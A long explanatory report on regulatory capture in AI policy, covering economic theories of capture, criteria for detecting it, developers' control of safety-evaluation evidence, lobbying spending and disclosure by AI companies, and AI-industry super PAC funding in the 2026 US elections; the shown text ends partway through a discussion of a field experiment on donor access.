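# Regulatory capture in AI policy: industry influence over legislatures and company-controlled safety evidence

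## What regulatory capture means and why AI companies hold most of the evidence

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because of the regulated industry's influence. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, trucking, airlines, broadcasting and banking. Commentators now apply it to artificial intelligence, where legislatures are still deciding what the rules should be. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in US state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025.

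AI companies can influence these rules in two ways. They can push lawmakers for the laws they want through lobbying, election spending and proposed amendments. They also test their own systems for danger, and they largely decide which results lawmakers and the public see.

### Stigler and the rules that keep rivals out

The modern theory begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The more common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have associated it with the article ever since.

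Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. The drawback of cash is that newcomers will arrive to share it. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil. The quota cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But the refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refiner, which the quota let them avoid.

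Industries therefore sought control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. In trucking, Stigler studied the weight limits that states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000-pound loads on trucks that served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more. Across the country, limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But better roads are also a good public reason to allow heavier trucks, so the pattern fits more than one explanation,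 a weakness that later scholars emphasized.

### Why five companies can outweigh 150 million people

An industry has far fewer votes than the public, so Stigler needed to explain how it could win. According to ProMarket (2021), the answer came from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large, scattered group of consumers.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $20 to each of 150 million adults. The total cost would be $1 billion and the total benefit $3 billion, so a legislature that compared the totals would pass the rule.

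A company with $200 million at stake comes out ahead by spending $10 million on lobbying if that cuts the rule's chance of passing by more than five percentage points, since 5% of $200 million is $10 million. An adult has $20 at stake, so a letter to a legislator that improved the rule's chances by one in a million would be worth two thousandths of a cent to the person who wrote it. The time it takes to read the bill is worth more than that, so most people will sensibly not read it.

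The adults could raise $150 million by giving a dollar each. But someone who pays nothing gets the same $20 as everybody else, so each has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The five companies face a milder form of it, because each can see whether the other four have paid, and the stakes are high enough that one company might fund the whole campaign by itself.

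The example is about incentives and does not predict who wins. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. The article's statistics on when states began to license occupations were also weak, with more than half of the coefficients not statistically significant. Stigler also expected an industry to struggle against organised opponents. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. In AI policy, the organised opponents may be advocacy groups or other industries.

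### Rules that are too weak, or that nobody enforces

In Stigler's account, the industry wants regulation and gets it. Later writers added the case where the industry wants less regulation. In a 2006 review that Dickinson quotes, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them, and broadly as special interests affecting any kind of state intervention. The broad meaning covers influence over legislatures as well as agencies, and campaigns for no rule at all, but it also includes influence that does no harm.

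In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter standard, under which capture happens when regulation repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This covers laws both as written and as applied, so a strong statute that an agency barely enforces can qualify. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture" and give preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, as one of its tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks and thrifts they supervised. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to reduce regulation is now probably far more common than pressure to expand it. The older form, in which industry seeks more regulation, still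 comes up in the AI debate, where critics accuse large developers of backing strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak from strong capture by subtracting a rule's costs (K) and the loss that capture causes (C) from the rule's benefits (B). If B − K − C is above zero, or above whatever minimum makes a rule worth having, capture is weak and the public is better off with the rule than without it. If the result is below that line, capture is strong. In the example of the five companies, B is $3 billion and K is $1 billion, so capture stays weak until it destroys $2 billion of value. If the companies win exemptions that destroy $1.5 billion, the public loses most of the rule's net benefit, but repeal would cost it the remaining $500 million. Evidence of capture alone therefore does not justify abolishing a rule.

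### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct definition of regulatory capture for AI. Capture occurs when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The outcome may lie in a policy's content, its enforcement or the design of the institutions that carry it out. A bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence is a policy failure, not capture. Most of the experts interviewed for the paper in early 2024 did not think US AI policy was captured at that point, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

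Industry influence alone does not amount to regulatory capture, because some of it is useful. Companies know things that lawmakers need to know, and a company that persuades a legislature to drop an unworkable clause may have helped the public.

An outcome that the industry likes is not enough to show capture either. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited the existing stations, and historians long treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter report a re-examination that found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision. As Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a policy may match the industry's wishes just because the industry's interest and the public's coincided on that point.

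Accusations of capture also call for care because they can serve the accuser's interests. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues that the losers of a policy fight are more likely than the winners to call the process captured. Wei and colleagues likewise doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture when doing so benefits them.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things: offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Turned into questions for a particular bill or law, these standards become:

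1. What did the public interest require?
2. What did the industry ask for?
3. What changed?
4. Is there evidence that the request caused the change?

Suppose a bill requires developers to submit their most powerful models to outside testing. Several companies write to the sponsor asking to have that clause removed, and the law passes without it. The letters and the two versions of the bill show what the companies asked for and what changed, but not why it changed. The sponsor may have dropped the clause because the governor threatened a veto, because no agency had the staff to run the tests, or because an independent expert had criticised it. Better evidence would be an amendment that copies a company's wording, or a statement from the sponsor explaining why the clause was removed.

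Scholars have often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. Writers have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. But as Carpenter and Moss observe, it shows only that one person with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

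A standard this high will miss some real cases, since much influence leaves no record. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. They add that when elected lawmakers weaken a rule, the change is less likely to be capture than if an agency had made it alone, because voters can hold lawmakers accountable.

In AI, the hardest of the four questions is what the public interest required. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what the goals of AI regulation should be and got 14 different answers. Nearly everyone wanted to prevent harm, but the answers also included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment, and a rule that serves one goal can damage another. Dickinson argues that legislatures should mostly leave AI to existing general law on harm, contracts and fraud, because nobody knows enough yet to write good rules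 for it. On that view, a company that defeats an AI bill may well have served the public. Someone who expects severe harm from AI will see the same event as capture, even if they agree with Dickinson on every fact about the lobbying.

One way to define the public interest is to take it from statutes that a legislature has already passed, as Carpenter suggests in ProMarket. That works when an agency fails to carry out its mandate, but it helps much less when the dispute is over whether to pass a statute at all, as in much of AI policy now. The alternative is to state the standard in each case, for example that people should learn about a dangerous test result before a model goes on sale. A reader who rejects the standard can then reject the conclusion too.

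### What a developer knows and a legislature does not

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety evaluations test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping a user break into a computer network. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, because a careless test can miss an ability the model has. A system card, which the developer publishes with the model, describes the tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the developer's own written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

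The developer has the model before anyone else does. It also has the training records, the versions it decided not to release and the test results it left out of the system card. A legislature has none of this unless the developer shares it voluntarily or is required to by law. This gap is called information asymmetry, and Dickinson describes two problems on the lawmakers' side. The first is that they may lack technical staff, since governments struggle to recruit and keep AI specialists. Hiring can fix that, but not the second problem, which is that even good technical staff would not know how a company deploys its systems, how users behave or what trade-offs the company made.

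Lawmakers ask AI companies for information because the companies hold most of the evidence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Asking companies for information is not a sign of capture. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries, where regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest can appear to favour business because they need its information. Relying on the industry may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

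*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the one large study of written evidence, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. It cites an earlier warning that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage in rulemaking by submitting large volumes of technical information. But at equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The paper concludes that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. This is evidence against one route of influence, but it leaves open the one that matters most for model safety, which is withholding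 evidence, because citation counts cover only what commenters chose to submit and miss unpublished test results.

Wei and colleagues call this other route information management, in which a company selectively shares, withholds or controls access to information, or gives out misleading information. A company can do much of this without stating anything false, for example through selective disclosure, where it publishes favourable results and withholds the rest.

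The rule that costs five companies $1 billion was worth passing because it brought each of 150 million adults $20, more than the break-even point of about $6.70. Suppose that this benefit depends on how often a model helps with fraud, and that only the developers have measured this. If they publish the tests in which the model refused and withhold the ones in which it helped, legislators might put the benefit at $2 per adult, or $300 million in all. They would then vote the rule down in good faith, believing that it costs more than it brings in. This would be capture under the definition of Wei and colleagues, because the public would lose a worthwhile rule through what the companies withheld. But an outsider who worked through the four questions would go wrong at the start, by using the same $2 estimate to decide what the public interest required.

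## How companies lobby legislators and shape what they know

Legislators often hear from AI developers but seldom see their unpublished test results. Much of that contact is lobbying, or paying people to influence officials' decisions about a law or policy. US law protects lobbying as a form of petitioning the government and requires companies to disclose part of it.

### From the first meeting to the last amendment

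Lobbyists first choose whom to approach. In the US Congress, a bill normally goes to a committee before the full chamber votes, so the sponsor, the committee chair and a handful of members have far more say over the wording than their roughly 500 colleagues. Lobbyists also visit the agencies that would apply the law. Between April and June 2026, lobbyists for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met lawmakers in both chambers and officials from the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Their business was urgent because in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company and its models went offline.

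The lobbyist then supplies facts and draft text. A congressional aide may cover AI along with banking and farming, and will often welcome a briefing, a list of side effects the bill's sponsor has missed, or a paragraph to paste into the bill. Small choices of wording can decide who a law applies to. For instance, a bill that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would apply to different companies than one that covers developers above a certain revenue.

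Testimony puts a company's case on the public record. The committee picks the witnesses, and Leach's study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings found that they came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Sometimes a company would rather not testify. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, alleges in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that the White House intervened so that the heads of Meta and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

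Companies also build coalitions, since a request looks less self-interested when several groups make it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced several groups that campaign against AI laws to former staff of one Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Its co-founder helps run Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A former vice president runs an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, and a separate project inside another non-profit, whose president also came from the firm. Another former executive lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz. A legislator who hears from all these groups could easily mistake them for independent organizations, although shared staff do not prove that they coordinate their messages in advance.

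Lobbyists return when a bill's text is being changed. Committees vote on amendments, party leaders negotiate, and the two chambers have to agree on one version, often quickly and with little public attention. Issue One, an opponent of Meta, accuses the company of trying at this stage to slip a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from child-safety and privacy claims. Confirming the accusation would require the proposed clause and evidence of who wrote it.

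### Buying votes or helping friends

Political scientists disagree about what lobbying achieves. In the exchange model, a legislator trades a vote or a smaller favour for something the company can provide, such as campaign money. Suppose a senator would lose support worth c at home by voting for an amendment, and the company offers help worth s. The senator accepts if s is greater than c, and the company makes the offer only if the vote is worth more to it than s.

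The exchange model predicts that companies will concentrate on undecided legislators, and that some of those legislators will vote differently as a result. Paying a senator who already supports the amendment would waste money, and a committed opponent has such a high c that buying their vote would cost too much.

The idea that lobbyists buy votes has two problems. An explicit trade of money for a vote is bribery, so neither side can write the deal down or go to court if the other breaks it. Lobbyists also spend a lot of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes.

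Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered a different explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). In their model, legislators lack the time and staff to pursue all their goals. A lobbyist picks legislators who share the company's goal and gives them policy information, political intelligence and labour. This help works like a matching grant because it is only useful to a legislator who also puts in some effort.

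Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours and splits them evenly between an AI bill and a hospital bill. A company that likes the AI bill offers to match every hour the office spends on it, so the office's 50 hours now yield 100 hours' worth of progress. The senator could even cut the office's time on the AI bill to 40 hours and still make more progress on both bills than before, with 80 hours' worth on AI and 60 on hospitals. The same offer would have no effect on a senator who dislikes the AI bill and spends no time on it, because there would be no hours to match.

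On this account, companies mostly lobby legislators who already agree with them, and the lobbying leads those legislators to work harder without changing their minds. It affects which bills get a hearing, how well sponsors draft them, and how many amendments are ready. A researcher who looked only at final votes could find no effect and wrongly conclude that lobbying does not matter.

Under the subsidy model, Olson's point about small and large groups implies that policy can drift toward the companies even if every legislator votes sincerely. Senators who want strict AI laws are also short of staff, but advocacy groups can give them fewer hours of help than companies can give their allies. The subsidy also includes facts that the company has selected, and a senator who regards the lobbyist as an ally has less reason to check them. That matters a good deal when the facts concern a model that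 only the developer has tested.

To decide between the models, researchers would want to know which legislators each company contacted and what those legislators did before and after. US lobbying reports have to list the chamber or agency contacted, but not the individual members.

### What AI companies spend in Washington

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) each set a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

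The two AI labs can be compared directly with Meta, Google and Microsoft over the first half of the year. The second-quarter figures below come from Axios. Meta's half-year total is the sum of its second-quarter figure and the first-quarter figure in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The other four half-year totals come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

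| Company | April–June 2026 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $13.1 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $2.22 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $5.75 million in those six months, less than Google alone and 44% of Meta's total. Their combined spending rose to 62% of Meta's in the third quarter. According to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), Meta spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023, and Anthropic, then new to lobbying, spent at least $50,000. Three years later, Meta's quarterly spending had grown by about a sixth, while Anthropic's was about 40 times higher.

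Meta's total probably overstates its spending on AI lobbying, because the largest technology companies report one sum for all their lobbying. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that these companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI have far narrower interests, so the gap between their spending on AI lobbying and Meta's may be smaller than the gap between the totals. The reports don't include enough detail to calculate it.

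The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't change what the three reported figures add up to. More likely, the watchdog added the income that outside lobbying firms reported from the same companies, which the companies should already have included in their own reports.

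Broader counts of AI lobbying include many organisations that do not build AI. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. It searched disclosures for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers", so a lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Some of these lobbyists oppose the developers. As early as 2023, the Recording Industry Association of America was lobbying over AI's use of creative work, and AARP, which represents older Americans, over age discrimination by hiring software. But Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders on AI-related lobbying in 2025, which earned lobbying firms almost $130 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

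The effect of the companies' spending is harder to determine. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Financial Times that the industry had resoundingly lost its fight to have Congress block state AI laws. Kak still judged it a good quarter for the companies because very little else had changed in regulation, and said their lobbying was why Washington had relied on mild signals instead of enforceable rules. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, reports both judgments.

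The second claim is difficult to test because most bills die whether or not anyone lobbies against them. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. Congress would have passed only a few of these even without lobbying. To attribute the other failures to lobbying, a researcher would have to find bills that had enough support to pass and lost it after companies intervened.

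### What companies disclose and what they can leave out

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported lobbying on subjects including the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, President Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Nvidia's subjects included 6G networks, quantum computing and export controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists concentrated on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.

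Companies can also describe their lobbying much more vaguely. For the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI filled in the computer-industry section of the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) with eight words: "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The entry doesn't show which bills the lobbyists discussed or which clauses they wanted changed.

Even a precise entry may not reveal which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls. In public, Anthropic has argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued against them. Adding their spending together as "industry lobbying on export controls" would combine two campaigns that partly cancel out.

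Published totals also differ between a parent company and its subsidiary. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One reports $5.3 million in lobbying spending for Alphabet, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, Google set up a lobbying subsidiary whose reports leave out lobbying by Google's executives, and the company declined to say how much spending this removes. Lobbying lawyers told the project that they knew of other companies with similar subsidiaries, but none that used them for this purpose.

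Most state lobbying is recorded in separate state registers. The State of Wisconsin's *Google LLC and its Affiliates*, for example, shows that Google is registered there and describes its interests as "Matters affecting Internet products and services". Calculating a national total would require gathering reports from many states with different rules. This is a serious gap for AI, because states have passed laws on it while Congress mostly has not.

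Trade associations report their lobbying separately from their members. Issue One found that TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, but an association's total does not show which member asked for what. A company can therefore take a moderate position under its own name and leave the harsher message to an association. Other industry groups meet officials without lobbying in the legal sense. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios reported that the group did not plan to lobby.

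The quarterly reports do not cover grants to think tanks or universities either. A company can fund a policy institute's research, and the institute's staff can then brief legislators as independent experts, without the payment appearing in the company's lobbying total.

### Agendas, research money and former staff

Companies can influence policy before a bill exists through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials take up and which solutions they consider. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, reports that OpenAI backed and collaborated with the White House on an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

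An order like this gives later debates a starting point, so legislators may discuss how to improve voluntary testing instead of whether to require it. But OpenAI's involvement in the order does not show which provisions the company proposed, or whether the Trump administration, which already favoured light regulation, would have chosen a voluntary scheme anyway. If OpenAI supplied the details of a plan that officials wanted, the episode fits the subsidy model better than the exchange model.

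Research funding affects what evidence exists when a legislature takes up a subject. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, its four member companies and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers, including those who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Such work is useful and had few other funders, but some of the money came from the companies whose models the researchers would examine.

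A funder can influence research without interfering with anyone's results. It can pay for research on how models might help terrorists, for example, and leave others to pay for research on how chatbots affect teenagers. Researchers who hope for another grant may also choose their questions with the funder in mind. Tran and colleagues cite work that compares AI companies' research funding and control of data and computing power with the strategies of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In the tobacco case, litigation uncovered internal documents that revealed the companies' intentions. Nothing comparable has emerged about the AI Safety Fund, so the fund is an example of a conflict of interest, not of a distorted finding.

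The movement of staff between government and industry, known as the revolving door, gives companies people who know how a legislature works and whom to call. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) reports that Tony Samp, once a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, became head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper and a lobbyist for OpenAI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills covered by that lobbying, including Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to publicly funded computing power.

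Hall and Deardorff would expect a company to hire someone with ties to a legislator who was already active on AI. The record does not show that Samp lobbied Heinrich personally or that the bill changed. Nor does it show that OpenAI's interest in the bill conflicted with the public's, since university researchers would also have gained from it. A stronger case would need a legislator who changed position after a former staffer lobbied them.

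### What researchers have measured

Three studies have tried to go beyond single cases. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences US policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (which includes lobbying) in 13, academic capture (industry influence over researchers) in 10, and information management in 9.

These figures count how many experts raised a subject, so one who thought agenda-setting mattered slightly counts the same as one who thought it decided everything. Seventeen people are also too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before much of the growth in spending. The study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate, and lobbying reports barely cover the channel most experts mentioned.

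In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from research and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were what they call narrative capture, such as the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

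The number depends heavily on where the researchers looked. Summits and treaty-style negotiations attract stories about corporate influence, so we cannot use 100 articles chosen around them to estimate how common the patterns are in ordinary lawmaking. Some of the instances also fall outside capture as Wei and colleagues define it. A company can break a privacy law without influencing any policy, and a company that argues that a rule would slow innovation may be right. Birhane and colleagues define corporate capture as public bodies coming to act for corporations instead of people, but they mostly counted what companies did. To show that this behaviour led to capture, researchers would have to trace a particular argument to a particular change in the law.

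Tran and colleagues came closest to observing what companies tell the government. They searched federal records for AI-related proposals and requests for information, and kept 40 that were mainly about AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and a few other categories, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract citations from these comments and checked its performance against comments they had labelled by hand.

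Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations, but trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government documents at 2.3 times. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies write from their own experience and their associations make the case with cited sources. If so, counting only the evidence in businesses' own comments understates how much industry as a whole supplies.

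The researchers also looked for organisations that cite their own work, which would be one way to steer regulators. Businesses cited themselves no more than other commenters did. 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. That finding is based on only 117 business citations, and the researchers offer it as a lead for further work.

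Their conclusion that comments alone offer little support for information capture is reasonable but narrow, because they could not observe what officials did with the evidence. An agency might ignore a university's 50 citations and act on one unsourced paragraph from a company that officials regard as the authority on its own product.

Research on other industries gives some idea of how often comments change federal rules. Early studies found little sign that business had more influence than other groups. Later work by Yackee and several co-authors, using more data, found that agencies responded to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But in Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two thirds of the comments that agencies cited came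 with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love explains this as a way to build a record that will survive a legal challenge.

The two findings are compatible, because most comments may achieve nothing while businesses still win a large share of the changes that agencies do make. Love's result is mainly a reason not to treat a mention in an agency's response as proof of influence. Nobody can yet repeat these tests for AI on any scale, because many of the proposals and requests that Tran and colleagues studied have not led to a binding rule.

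## Election spending by AI companies and their investors

Unlike lobbying, election spending can change who holds office. AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on the US elections of November 2026. By late September, they had given more than $180 million to allied political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### How a super PAC network works

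A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It buys its own advertisements, mailings and text messages, and reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The two main AI networks have almost the same structure. In each, a lead committee collects large gifts, one affiliate works in Democratic races, and another works in Republican races, so the same donors can help allies in both parties. Each network also has a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. If the non-profit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the non-profit rather than the people who supplied the money. Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money in elections, lists the parts of each network.

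| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Stated aim | One national set of light rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |

The lead committee of the Leading the Future network had taken in $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, but $47 million of the payments went to other committees. Adding those payments to the affiliates' advertising spending counts much of the money twice. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this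 breaks disclosure rules.

### Who paid

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Those gifts make up nearly everything the lead committee had received by mid-October. OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the group, although its policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

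In April, Leading the Future announced a much larger total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit describes this as money committed, so the figure probably includes pledges that donors had not yet paid. Brockman, one of the donors, backed out of giving a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

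Public First's largest known funder is Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the non-profit's $80 million, but this seems to combine figures from different dates. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the non-profit had passed that total by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, or a quarter. The second gift would have raised Anthropic's share to no more than about 40%. Much of the rest came from undisclosed sources, which the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put at $30 million.

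Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action may use Anthropic's gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence the election of any candidate. The gifts may still help the network's election work. If the non-profit had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on education, Anthropic's gift would free that money for campaigns, but it would free nothing if the non-profit would otherwise have done no education work. Anthropic has also set up an ordinary PAC, which may give directly to candidates. Its employees fund the PAC through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

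Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists a California committee, along with $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million for two newer committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. These figures probably overlap. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) gives $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for the California committee. Those add up to exactly $65 million, which is more likely to be Meta's total. By June, Meta's committees had spent only about $1.9 million, in Texas and Illinois, and the two largest were dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

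### Winning seats, getting meetings and deterring bills

Election spending could influence AI law by changing who wins, by giving donors access to legislators, or by deterring legislators who see a colleague attacked. A donor who wants to change who wins should spend on close races. A donor who wants access can spend on candidates who are certain to win, and an attack meant to deter other legislators can work even if its target wins.

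The best evidence on access is a field experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 legislators in the House of Representatives to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The legislators all belonged to one party and had not yet cosponsored the bill. The CREDO members seeking meetings had all donated to political campaigns.

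Kalla and Broockman sorted similar offices into groups of three and chose one office in each group at random. The email to that office described the visitors as political donors, while the emails to the other two called them constituents. The requests were otherwise the same, and neither version said that the visitors had given to the legislator being contacted.

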